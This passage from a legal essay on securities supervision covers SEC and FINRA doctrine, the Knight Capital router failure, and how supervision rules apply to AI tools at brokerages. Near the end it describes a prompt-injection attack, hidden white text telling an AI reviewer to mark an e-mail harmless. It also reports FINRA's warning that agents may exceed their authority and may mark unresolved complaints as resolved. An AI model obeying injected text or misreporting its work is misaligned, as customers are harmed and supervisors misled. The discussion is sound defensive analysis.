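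The timing of the regulators' warnings helped Upton's defense. The SEC had known since 1986 that several firms were using the practice, but its only public response before Upton's firm stopped was one settled order in March 1988. The New York Stock Exchange first warned its members in August 1989, three months after Upton had ended the practice in response to a telephone call from the SEC's staff. An exchange examiner had told one of Upton's subordinates in late 1988 that the practice was questionable, but the Second Circuit did not regard an informal remark as notice of a change in the SEC's policy.

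*Upton* protects a supervisor when the rule the subordinate broke was unclear. It does not hold that "failed reasonably to supervise" is too vague. Kolar made a related fair-notice argument, that the SEC had not announced its broad definition of a supervisor until four months after he interviewed Turner. The SEC replied that the definition was consistent with a 1989 decision and that the charges against him ran until 1995. Fair-notice arguments are unlikely to help much in cases of ordinary fraud, since managers know that salesmen may not lie to customers.

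### Did the SEC replace the law Congress wrote?

Catalano argues that the SEC abandoned the 1964 design almost at once and went back to its older theory of a general duty to supervise with "utmost vigilance". In his view, this moved the main responsibility from firms to individual managers, who are less able to carry it, and gave more credit for reacting to wrongdoing than for preventing it. He also considers this arbitrary, because a manager can't know in advance how much vigilance will be enough.

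His evidence includes *F. S. Johns & Co.* (1966), in which the head trader of a brokerage with about a hundred employees had published false price quotations to help another firm commit fraud. Nobody else at the brokerage was involved. The SEC cited *Reynolds* and held that the brokerage's poor supervision made it a participant in the fraud. Congress had already made supervision a separate charge in the 1964 amendments, but the events came before them, so the SEC still had to proceed against the firm to reach the trader. The stronger example is *Paine, Webber*, in which the SEC cited *Reynolds* again as the measure of reasonable supervision.

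The SEC's answer, that Congress had merely codified its older standards, had some support. The Senate committee wrote in 1963 that the SEC had "long held" that brokers have a duty to supervise their employees, and that the bill would put the law on this subject into the statute. The lawyers Richard Phillips and Morgan Shipman wrote in the *Duke Law Journal* in 1964 that the new provision largely codified the SEC's doctrines on supervision.

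This is a good answer about the charge, but it does not address the defense. None of the older decisions contained the words "insofar as practicable" or excused a manager who had followed sensible procedures. In *Sutro*, the SEC found against a managing partner who had banned the misconduct and disciplined people for it. Congress would not have needed a safe harbor if it had wanted only to codify such decisions.

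Later decisions follow the statute more closely than Catalano's account suggests. Judge Mahony applied both conditions of the defense as written. He called for "particular vigilance" only after a sign of irregularity, which is easier to justify than constant vigilance over everyone. But *Kolar* supports Catalano's complaint that the SEC cares more about how supervisors react to problems than about the systems they have in place, since Dean Witter's unchallenged procedures did not protect Kolar once he had received the telephone call.

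Catalano also cites a claim, dating from 2000, that no failure-to-supervise charge against a firm had ever been dismissed. Whether or not it was accurate then, the claim was out of date within about a year. Judge Mahony dismissed the charge against Dean Witter in January 2001, and the dismissal became final on February 27 because neither side appealed and the Commission chose not to review it, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Dean Witter Reynolds Inc. and Dennis W. Peterson* (2001). *Paine, Webber* is consistent with the claim, because the examiner would have dismissed the charge and the Commission refused. The cases of Upton, Yancey, Kolar and Gorgia have no bearing on it because they concerned individuals.

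The Special Study reported in 1963 that when a firm discovered and reported a salesman's misconduct, the NASD, the industry's own regulator, would charge the firm with poor supervision to gain jurisdiction over the salesman, then generally dismiss the charge against the firm. Among the SEC cases discussed here, the Dean Witter dismissal is modest evidence that firms can win. It came from one judge, the commissioners never considered the case, and no firm was cleared in any of the others.

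### How much hindsight distorts the judgment

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think an event was more predictable once they know it happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested its effect on legal judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They gave people evidence about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. One group considered the question at an imagined planning hearing, before any flood. Another considered parallel evidence at an imagined trial, after a flood had damaged someone's property, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution.

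In the first group, 24 percent thought the city should take the precaution, while 57 percent of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. So most of the second group faulted a decision that about three-quarters of the first group would have made. A third group also judged the city after the flood, but with instructions designed to counteract hindsight, which made no significant difference.

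Later experiments have found similar effects with other facts. Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne found a similar effect in 1999 among adults eligible for jury service, who judged a railroad's decisions before or after an accident. Judges and commissioners decide supervision cases, so a German study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) is more relevant. They gave professional judges a negligence case and found that those who knew about the harm considered it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent. None of these experiments involved brokerage supervision, where the decision-maker also reads a long record and has to give written reasons. The experiments give good reason to expect some bias in supervision cases, but they can't be used to estimate how many supervisors have lost because of it.

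It is also hard to remove. Padgett had tried to avoid it in the SEC's case against Dean Witter by using only the information the firm had at each date, but he knew which accounts to study. The customers' accounts were not Oberholzer's most active, and the manager of the two offices had 90 to 110 order tickets to review each day. A warning that looks obvious in a file about four customers may have been one of many similar items the manager saw.

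Even judges with no bias would see only the cases in which a supervisor turned out to be wrong. Suppose that one of every 200 customers who tell Ruiz they are happy with their accounts has been coached by a dishonest salesman. If she believes them all, she is right 199 times, but the SEC will bring a case only about the other one. Being right 199 times still does not prove that she was careful enough. If a $5 follow-up letter had an even chance of exposing the fraud and each fraud would cost $40,000, sending the letter to everyone would prevent, on average, $100 of harm for each $5 spent, so she should have sent it. Judges should ask whether a further check was worth making for all 200 customers, given what she knew about them at the time.

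Judge Kelly came close to this approach in Kolar's case. He gave little weight to several steps that the SEC's expert had recommended, including a request to state officials, after the expert admitted that they would not have helped. This also used hindsight, though in Kolar's favor. Kelly kept five steps, all of which a manager with Czerny's tip could have thought of the same afternoon.

### When a compliance officer counts as a supervisor

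Compliance officers advise a firm on the rules and look for breaches, but they often have no power to discipline anyone. For this reason, it was unclear whether Dean Witter's analysts counted as supervisors, or whether Urban did, a general counsel whose case ended in a tied vote in 2012. If compliance officers and lawyers become responsible for fixing every problem they notice, they have a reason to stay out of difficult cases.

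In Regulatory Notice 22-10 (2022), FINRA explained when a chief compliance officer can be liable under its own supervision rule. It said the rule places the duty to supervise on the firm, acting through its president and business managers, and the title of chief compliance officer alone does not create liability. The officer can be liable only if the firm has assigned the officer supervisory duties, in its written procedures or otherwise, and the officer fails to carry them out reasonably. For example, a president who asks the compliance officer to take charge of a troubled branch may have made that officer a supervisor, even if the written procedures have not changed.

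Even then, FINRA will not always bring a charge. Several factors weigh in favor of one:

- the officer knew of multiple red flags or actual misconduct and did nothing about them;
- the officer failed to establish, maintain or enforce the written procedures for which he or she was responsible;
- the failure led to a violation;
- the violation harmed customers or was very likely to.

Others weigh against it:

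- the firm gave the officer too little staff, money or training;
- the officer had too many competing duties;
- the firm defined the supervisory duties poorly or divided them confusingly;
- a merger, new business or new hires meant that the officer needed time to update the firm's systems;
- the officer made a good-faith effort to do the job, for example by taking such problems to senior management.

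FINRA also considers whether the firm or another executive would be a more appropriate target, and whether an informal warning would do.

A charge remains likely in cases like *In the Matter of the Application of John A. Chepak* (2000), in which the SEC upheld the NASD's sanctions against Chepak, a compliance officer who had failed to establish, maintain and enforce procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance.

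The notice partly answers Catalano's objection that regulators blame individuals for the firm's failures. If Ruiz's employer gave one compliance officer 400 branches to watch and ignored her requests for help, FINRA would have good reason to charge the firm instead of her. But the factors guide FINRA's choice of whom to charge and are not a new defense. They also do not bind the SEC, which applies the statute.

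### Most cases settle

Few findings about reasonable supervision come from a contested hearing, because most respondents settle, usually without admitting anything. The managers closest to the wrongdoing in both Dean Witter cases settled. Auwinger accepted a three-month suspension from the industry, a further nine-month suspension from supervisory work and a $10,000 penalty. The Troy manager accepted the same suspensions and a $5,000 penalty. No judge decided whether either man's supervision had been unreasonable. A ruling on Auwinger's telephone call to Huey would have helped show how hard a manager has to press a customer who sounds content.

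A settled order can also rest on law that a court would not accept. The head of the money management department in Upton's firm agreed in 1992 to a nine-month suspension for the loan switching. In 1996 the Second Circuit held that Upton could not have been expected to know that the same practice was a violation, and it gave little weight to the earlier settled order against another firm. But the SEC said in Kolar's case that it could use an opinion issued with a settlement to explain how it would decide later cases. Firms therefore have to treat settled orders as a guide to what the SEC will demand, even though no one argued against the SEC's position in them.

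Kolar's penalty gives supervisors another reason to settle. He could hardly have contested the charge without insisting that his supervision had been reasonable. But the Commission took his continued insistence as a sign that he might make the same mistake again, and rejected his plea for leniency partly for that reason.

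## How the standard works when software trades

Dean Witter's computer picked out suspicious accounts once a month. Monthly supervision can work when people place the orders, because a dishonest salesman usually needs months to drain an account. A faulty trading program can do more damage than a drained account before anyone reads the monthly report.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the Market Access Rule, gives the example of a malfunctioning trading program that keeps sending orders for 300 shares at $20 each. Such programs could by then send more than 1,000 orders a second, so if the firm took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Two minutes would be quick for a human supervisor. Ruiz, who reads the previous day's trades each morning in Tucson, would learn of it the next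 day.

Only a registered broker-dealer can be a member of an exchange, so a hedge fund that wants to trade there directly has to use a member's identification code. Some member firms let customers do this without passing the orders through the firm's own systems. In the extreme case, known as "naked" access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The firm was legally responsible for every trade under its code, but it might not know what those trades were. Some firms relied only on the customer's assurance that it had proper controls.

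The SEC proposed a rule against this in January 2010. On May 6, share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered. When the SEC adopted the rule that November, it cited the episode as an example of how fast trouble could spread.

### The controls an order must pass

Rule 15c3-5 applies to any firm with access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders. The firm must have controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access, and many of the controls must work automatically before an order reaches the market. The rule covers a firm's own trading and ordinary customer orders as well as naked access. Several firms objected that only naked access was dangerous enough to need the rule. The SEC replied that a computer can malfunction, or a person can mistype, no matter whose order it is.

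Every customer must have a credit limit, and the firm must set a capital limit for its own trading. The system must reject any order that would exceed these limits. The firm should look into a customer's finances and trading patterns before choosing the customer's limit, and record its reasons. The system must count orders when they are entered, not when they trade, because a fast program can commit the firm to more than it can afford before the first trades are reported. Some strategies trade on only a small share of their orders, so the firm may use a reasonable model to discount open orders, provided it keeps checking the model's accuracy. It may also divide a limit among venues. A customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each, but the firm could not shift any unused amount from one exchange to another.

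The system must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of line or they seem to repeat earlier orders. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Comparing the order with the market price would catch that error. Duplicates are harder to catch, since some customers have good reasons to send many identical orders, and the SEC told firms to take each customer's habits into account.

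The system must also check legal requirements that have to be met before an order is entered. A firm that sells shares it does not own must mark the order as a short sale and, at a minimum, have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow the shares in time to deliver them. The system must enforce trading halts and block orders in any security that the firm or customer is not allowed to trade. The firm must also limit access to its trading systems to people it has approved.

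Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, but they do not have to search them for fraud right away. This leaves a large role for later review, since manipulation, like churning, may show up only across many orders.

The rule requires every order to pass automated checks, whereas the risk-based review that FINRA permits under Rule 3110 lets a firm leave its safest trades without detailed review by a person. Cost explains much of the difference, because an automated check, unlike a human review, costs almost nothing per order once the firm has built it. Building it can be expensive, but the SEC and commenters disagreed about how expensive. The SEC estimated that a firm hiring outsiders would pay about $35,000 on average to set up the technology, while two commenters put the annual cost of outside services or systems at more than $1 million and more than $2 million.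 The SEC said its average was low because most firms already had most of what they needed.

The firm still has to use judgment in setting the limits. A limit that is too loose lets errors through, and one that is too tight blocks customers' genuine orders. The SEC expected a firm serving small investors to set different limits from one serving high-speed traders.

### Who may change the limits

The firm must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can buy software from a supplier or use tools that an exchange provides, but its own staff must be able to watch the controls in real time, and nobody else may decide to change the settings. The firm must also investigate whether the software works. The SEC said that relying on the supplier's word was not enough, even if the supplier was an exchange.

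The supplier must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. Some commenters argued that a sophisticated customer's own software might be just as good. The SEC did not dispute this, but it considered the risks too great to let customers police themselves. A customer may add stricter limits of its own, but the firm must still have limits that do not depend on them.

The one exception covers legal checks that require knowledge of the ultimate customer. If that customer deals with a second broker-dealer, which sends the orders through the first, the first firm may assign those checks to the second by written contract. The first firm must have good reason to think the second is better placed to do the checks, must keep reviewing how well they work, and remains responsible if they fail.

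At least once a year, the firm must review whether its controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Several commenters wanted a risk or compliance officer to certify instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive because it wanted the firm's most senior management to take responsibility.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

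Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed U.S. shares in 2011 and 2012. One of its main systems was an automated router that split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to different venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in the router, but left the code on its servers. A counter had tracked the shares Power Peg traded so that the function would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change did no harm for seven years because nobody switched Power Peg on.

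In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that used to activate Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. It installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a check.

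When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information did not reach the router. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and it lost more than $460 million.

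In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. Nobody acted on the warnings before trading began at 9:30.

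When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these were coming from. The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started up on those servers too.

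### What the SEC considered unreasonable

The SEC treated Knight's lack of reasonably designed controls as the violation, rather than the technician's mistake. It found that Knight had lacked such controls since at least July 2011, so the firm had been breaking the rule for a year before the router failed. A charge of failing to supervise would have required the SEC to find that an employee had broken the securities laws, but this charge did not.

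The most serious gap was that no automatic limit covered the whole firm. The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. Staff were supposed to notice a breach on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, gave no alerts and lagged in heavy trading.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If they had grown steadily, an automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the episode in about a second. A limit fifty times higher, at $100 million, would still have ended it in under a minute. If losses rose in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost about $7 million, a small fraction of what it actually lost.

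The SEC also criticized where Knight had put its other controls. The firm checked customers' orders for errors before they reached the router, but it had no adequate check on the new "child" orders the router created from them. Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It did have one control on the price of child orders, but this did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

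The SEC also found that Knight had no written procedures for installing code on the router, though other groups at the firm had them, and that it did not require staff to retest old code after changing it. The technology staff had no clear instructions about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. But the reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An earlier accident should have prompted that question. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the causes of that error but did not look for others like it.

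The chief executive's certification was defective too. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls and procedures did comply. The chief executive had not noticed this drafting error. The wording matters, even next to a $460 million loss, because a firm can have a process for complying and still not comply, and the certification is meant to make the chief executive ask whether the controls work.

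Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge tested them, and the SEC's reasoning relies partly on hindsight. The SEC said in its order that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the disaster, as could a procedure for monitoring the e-mails. The criticism about the double-check holds up well, because checking eight servers takes little effort and the danger of missing one is obvious in advance. The e-mails are weaker evidence, because the SEC did not say how many other automatic messages the same people received, and the 97 e-mails are easy to pick out only once someone knows they matter. The criticism about the missing limit does not depend on hindsight, because the rule expressly required one.

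The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to a censure, a review of its systems by an independent consultant and a $12 million penalty, which was less than 3 percent of what it had already lost. The risk of such a loss gave Knight a strong financial reason to install an automatic limit, but it had not done so. This is some support for naming the control in a rule instead of relying on firms' fear of losses.

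### Testing, stopping and the people who write the code

Rule 15c3-5 covers limits on orders in much more detail than how a firm should write and install its software. FINRA addressed this in 2015 with *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, a list of suggested practices drawn largely from its examinations and investigations of firms that trade by algorithm. The notice extended supervision to every stage of an algorithm's development, whereas a firm might otherwise review only the resulting trades.

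Before release, people other than the developers should test the code in an environment separate from live trading. The firm should keep a record of the tests and how it fixed any serious defects. It should also have a short description of each algorithm's purpose that a supervisor can understand without reading the code. Where feasible, a new algorithm should start in a small pilot and expand only as the firm confirms the results. Knight had installed its code in stages, but the program it was written for did not open until August 1, so the staged installation could not test how the code would handle the program's orders.

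After release, the firm should watch a new algorithm closely in real time and have alerts that quickly reveal unexpected behavior. It should be able to disable the algorithm in very few steps. FINRA also advised firms to monitor how their algorithms interact, since two programs that each work properly can trade with each other.

Like the NASD in 1999, FINRA conceded that reasonable supervision will not prevent every failure and warned that following its suggestions would not necessarily satisfy a firm's obligations.

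By this point the standard had a fairly definite meaning for fast software. A reasonably designed system sets hard limits that apply before the software acts, tests the software before release, and gives someone the authority and the means to stop it. Human review supplements these controls, mainly by looking for fraud that builds up over many orders. The limits have more legal force because they come from the text of a rule, while the requirements for testing and stopping rest mostly on guidance and a settled order that interprets the rule's general language.

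The regulators also wanted to know who was responsible for the code. FINRA (2016) proposed that people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm should register as securities traders, along with those who supervise that work day to day. The SEC approved the change, and FINRA announced it in Regulatory Notice 16-21. Under Rule 3110, a firm must assign a supervisor to each registered developer, as it must for each registered salesman.

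The requirement does not cover everyone who writes code. In an example from Mondaq's *Registration of Associated Persons With Algorithmic Trading Responsibilities*, a lead developer who discusses the desired strategy with the head trader and directs the team that builds it must register. According to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, someone who only orders a change to a strategy's parameters may also have to register, because FINRA can treat the change as a significant modification. But if an outside company designed and built the whole algorithm, nobody at the firm has to register because of it.

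The SEC's notice of the proposal also excluded systems that only pass whole orders to a market. Knight's router split orders up, so it would not have qualified for that exclusion. But registration would probably not have prevented the accident, because the technician who missed the eighth server was installing the code, not designing it. Registration makes it easier to identify who chose a bad strategy, but it is less useful for preventing mistakes in how a strategy is carried out.

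### Recent developments

In June 2026, the SEC proposed a change that would affect peripheral parts of the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). The proposal mainly concerns Rule 611, which generally requires trading venues to have policies to prevent trades at prices worse than those displayed elsewhere. Exchanges comply partly by using brokers to route orders to other venues. Because those orders have just passed one firm's controls, the Market Access Rule exempts the routing brokers from most of its requirements, though they must still block erroneous and duplicate orders.

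According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), the SEC has proposed repealing Rule 611 and making conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5. Without Rule 611, the exemption for routing stock orders would need a new basis or would lapse, while the exemption for listed options could stay because the proposal does not cover options. Firms would also no longer have to check some conditions for a special order type that exists because of Rule 611. The proposal would not remove the limits that Knight lacked. Comments were due by August 17, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026).

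Much smaller faults than Knight's have also led to penalties. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange censured the firm and fined it $85,000 under Rule 15c3-5, in a settlement between July 2025 and June 2026. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* gives details of what appears to be the same case, without naming the firm. For shares priced above $50, the firm's price control allowed orders up to 5 percent away from the reference price during regular hours. The exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3 percent, and the firm gave no reasonable explanation for the difference. An order for a $100 share could therefore be $4 off and pass the firm's check, although the exchange might consider the resulting trade clearly erroneous. At least at the firm's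 predecessor, the control also did not apply to orders that customers had amended electronically.

The firm had also used "soft blocks", which stop an order until a trader overrides them. Until July 2025 it had no system for recording and reviewing the overrides. A soft block avoids rejecting an unusual but genuine order, but it relies on the judgment of a trader who wants the order to go through. Without a record of the overrides, a supervisor cannot tell whether traders are considering each warning or dismissing them all.

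## How the present rules apply to AI tools and AI agents in brokerage firms

The Market Access Rule, which Knight Capital broke, lists the controls an order must pass, and orders that an AI agent sends to an exchange must pass them too. But brokerage firms use AI mostly for documents, messages and paperwork, which the rule does not cover. For those uses, firms have to apply general rules about supervising people.

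Section 15(b)(4)(E) requires a violation by "another person", and Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise the activities of "each associated person". The Exchange Act defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body, so an AI agent is not a person under the Act.

Suppose Ruiz's firm gives the Tucson branch an AI agent that answers customers' e-mails. The retired teacher asks where to put her savings, and the agent replies that a certain high-yield bond fund cannot lose money. She buys the fund, and its value falls by a third. Nobody told the agent to make that claim, and nobody read the message before it went out.

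### Whose conduct the rules cover

For most purposes, the law treats the message as the firm's own. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) similarly states that a firm answers for its communications whether a person or an AI tool wrote them. Because a program can't commit a legal wrong, the firm answers for the message as if it were the author. This differs slightly from vicarious liability, under which the firm answered for Keane's own wrong in deceiving the teacher because it employed him.

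Whether the firm has broken the law depends on the charge. FINRA's Rule 2210 prohibits false or misleading claims in a firm's communications, and FINRA need not show that anyone meant to mislead. The SEC's main antifraud rule requires intent or recklessness, and the SEC would have to find it in a human being, such as an executive who knew that the agent made such claims and left it running. If people at the firm were only careless, the SEC can use the parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 that the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) require only negligence.

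A supervision charge against Ruiz is harder to bring because the SEC would have to find someone under her supervision who broke the securities laws. The best candidate is the employee who wrote the agent's instructions, but that employee probably works at head office and reports to somebody else. If no employee broke the law, there is no one Ruiz can be charged with failing to supervise. The SEC could argue that the firm itself was the violator, since a company is legally a person, and that its executives supervised it. That argument might work against a president who ran the whole business, but not against Ruiz, because a branch manager does not supervise the firm.

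In January 2025 Two Sigma, an investment adviser that uses computer models to trade, settled SEC charges that included failing to supervise an employee who had made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models. The penalties, which also covered other charges, totaled $90 million. The supervision charge fitted the statute because a person had changed the models, but in the teacher's case the SEC might find no comparable person.

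The gap also removes the defense, which protects someone accused of failing to supervise "any other person". If the SEC charges Ruiz's firm directly with making a misleading statement, the firm can't use the defense, however carefully it tested the agent. It can still argue that it wasn't negligent, if the charge depends on negligence, or ask for leniency. When a firm replaces a salesman with an agent, the branch manager faces less risk of liability, and the firm can use the defense less often. Catalano wants the law to treat supervision as mainly the firm's job. Automation moves the law in that direction, but without the protection he thinks Congress meant firms to have.

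The gap in Rule 3110 is much smaller. The rule requires written procedures for both the "types of business" in which a firm engages and the activities of its associated persons. Its review requirements cover the firm's transactions and correspondence, whether a person or an agent produced them. A firm that lets an agent write to customers but cannot check its messages could therefore breach the rule even if the agent has not misled anyone. The people who choose the agent, write its instructions and watch its output are also associated persons, so the firm must supervise that work too.

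### Tools that draft, answer and act

FINRA (2025) found in its annual oversight report for 2026 that member firms used generative AI most often to summarize documents and extract information from them. The existing rules handle this fairly well. If Keane drafts a letter with an AI tool and sends it, the letter is his and Ruiz reviews it as before. But she may have many more letters to review, and a confidently worded summary of a fund's prospectus that leaves out the fees can mislead Keane as easily as his customers.

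An agent that writes to customers directly is harder to fit into the rules. In its May 2024 answers to common questions about Rule 2210, FINRA treated chatbot messages as potentially subject to the ordinary communications rules, as freewritings.law's *Frequently Asked Questions for FINRA Member Firms on AI Use* (2024) explains. Under those rules, a written message sent to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a principal generally has to approve it in advance if it promotes the firm's products. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm can review according to risk.

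This distinction works only if someone can count how many customers received the same message. If the agent recommends the same fund to 1,000 customers in slightly different words, the firm has sent either one retail communication or 1,000 pieces of correspondence. Under the second reading, the firm could avoid advance approval by having software reword an advertisement for each customer. FINRA cited the distinction's dependence on how widely a message is distributed as one reason for its July 2026 proposal to let firms decide, based on risk, which communications to approve in advance.

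The proposal would make the count much less important. Firms would consider factors such as the complexity of the product and whether a message seems tailored to one person. For AI-generated messages, they could also consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. How closely a firm reviews these messages could then depend partly on how well someone had checked the tool.

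Agents that carry out tasks create a different problem, because a reviewer who sees only the final message may miss the step that went wrong. Suppose a thief, writing from an account that looks like the teacher's, asks the firm to change her address. The agent reads the e-mail, finds her account, edits the record and sends a confirmation. The agent's only mistake is to treat the e-mail as hers. Rule 3110 already requires the firm to confirm such a change with the customer, but that check fails if the agent sends the confirmation to the thief's e-mail address. The firm needs to run the confirmation separately from the agent, using contact details that the agent cannot alter.

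### When AI does the reviewing

The statutory defense suits AI much better when a firm uses the AI to supervise people. If Keane churns an account and an AI system was meant to catch him, the violator is a person and the software is part of the firm's "system for applying" its procedures. The defense doesn't require a human to carry out every step. Dean Witter won its case in 2001 with a system in which a computer chose the accounts for analysts to examine.

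The firm must be able to show that it had good reason to expect the software to work. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) advised that if a firm uses generative AI to supervise, for example to review e-mail, its policies "should address" model risk management, data privacy, and the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. Eighteen months later, FINRA wrote only that such policies "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. The softer wording makes little legal difference, since neither document created a requirement and Rule 3110 did not change. FINRA did not define these three terms in either document, but each corresponds to a way a reviewing tool can fail.

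Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of a program that screens messages for complaints. Suppose a branch receives 10,000 messages in a week, of which 20 contain complaints. A program that flagged nothing would classify 99.8 percent of them correctly but would be useless. A better program might catch 18 of the complaints and wrongly flag 2 percent of the other messages, or about 200. Staff would then read about 218 messages, of which about one in twelve would be a complaint. The firm needs to know both the share of complaints the program misses and the share of other messages it wrongly flags. It also needs another way to find the two missed complaints, because FINRA requires it to capture every written complaint.

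A reliable tool keeps working from one week to the next. But language models can give different answers to the same question, and a supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The firm could keep 200 old messages, half of them complaints, and run them through the tool after every update. If the tool caught 90 of the 100 complaints in March and only 70 in April, the firm should stop relying on it until someone finds out why. FINRA suggests recording which version of a model the firm used and when. This record also helps an investigator work out what the tool could have caught at the time.

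Integrity means, roughly, that the tool receives complete data and that nobody has tampered with its data or its instructions. If the tool is a language model, the people under review can try to tamper with it through the messages they write. Keane could add a line of white text to an e-mail, invisible to the teacher, instructing the model to mark the message as harmless. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) discusses this technique, known as prompt injection, as an attack by outsiders, but a salesman has the same opportunity and knows more about the firm's system. A keyword filter can miss messages, but it isn't open to this attack because it doesn't follow instructions in the text it scans.

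The principal who has to review the criteria for selecting trades can easily check a threshold of $500 in monthly commissions. But if the criteria are a page of written instructions to a language model, the principal can read every word and still not know which trades the model will select. A sensible review would cover both the instructions and the results of tests on past trades. Supervisors also can't rely on the tool indefinitely. If it has flagged nothing in Tucson for two months, Ruiz may have reasonable cause to believe that the system is not working, and she would then lose the second part of the defense.

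A firm should also be wary of using the same model to write messages and to check them. Rule 3110's limits on self-supervision apply to people, but the reason for them also applies here, because a model that gets a fund's fee wrong when it drafts a letter will probably miss the error when it reviews the letter.

Human review is not necessarily better, because principals also approve noncompliant communications. A principal has to approve a retail communication before the firm files it with FINRA. According to FINRA, firms filed 172,898 such communications after first use between 2023 and 2025, and its staff found 10 percent of them noncompliant. The share was 69 percent among the 1,295 communications that new firms filed in their first year. Some of the faults were technical, and the figures do not show how many bad drafts the principals stopped. Still, they suggest that a firm should test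 an AI reviewer against what its principals catch in the same documents. FINRA accepts that AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed system if firms have "vetted, tested and monitored" them.

### What FINRA has said about agents

FINRA's main message in its 2024 notice was that its rules are "technology neutral", meaning that they apply to a firm's use of AI as they do to its use of any other tool. This includes AI that a supplier has built into a product the firm already uses. FINRA advised firms to evaluate generative AI tools before deploying them and invited questions about how particular rules apply. It did not discuss AI agents.

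FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in the report it released on December 9, 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously performing and completing tasks on behalf of a user". It warned that they may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or disclose sensitive data. A general-purpose agent may also lack the knowledge a specialized job requires, and a long chain of steps can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. Badly chosen goals are another danger. An agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly, for instance, may learn to mark unresolved ones as resolved.

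FINRA suggested in general terms that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require a person's involvement, and how to track and restrict what the agent does. For generative AI overall, it also mentioned storing prompts and outputs and having people check the results regularly.

On January 27, 2026, Greg Ruppert, the FINRA executive in charge of regulatory operations, published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post based on conversations with firms. He observed that agents "lack tacit knowledge" and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on. Ruiz can expect even a new salesman to know without being told that he should not promise a customer a profit, and she can ask him to explain a strange trade. She may not be able to count on either with an agent. Ruppert listed six types of agent that firms were beginning to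 explore, including agents that talk to customers, write software and execute trades. Two of the six detect fraud or watch for improper trading, so a firm may have to supervise agents that help supervise its staff. He asked firms for feedback and announced no new requirements.

FINRA became more specific in its oversight report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The true share may be higher, since some firms may not count AI features in other companies' products. The share of brokers and customers affected would also be higher if the largest firms were the most likely to use AI.

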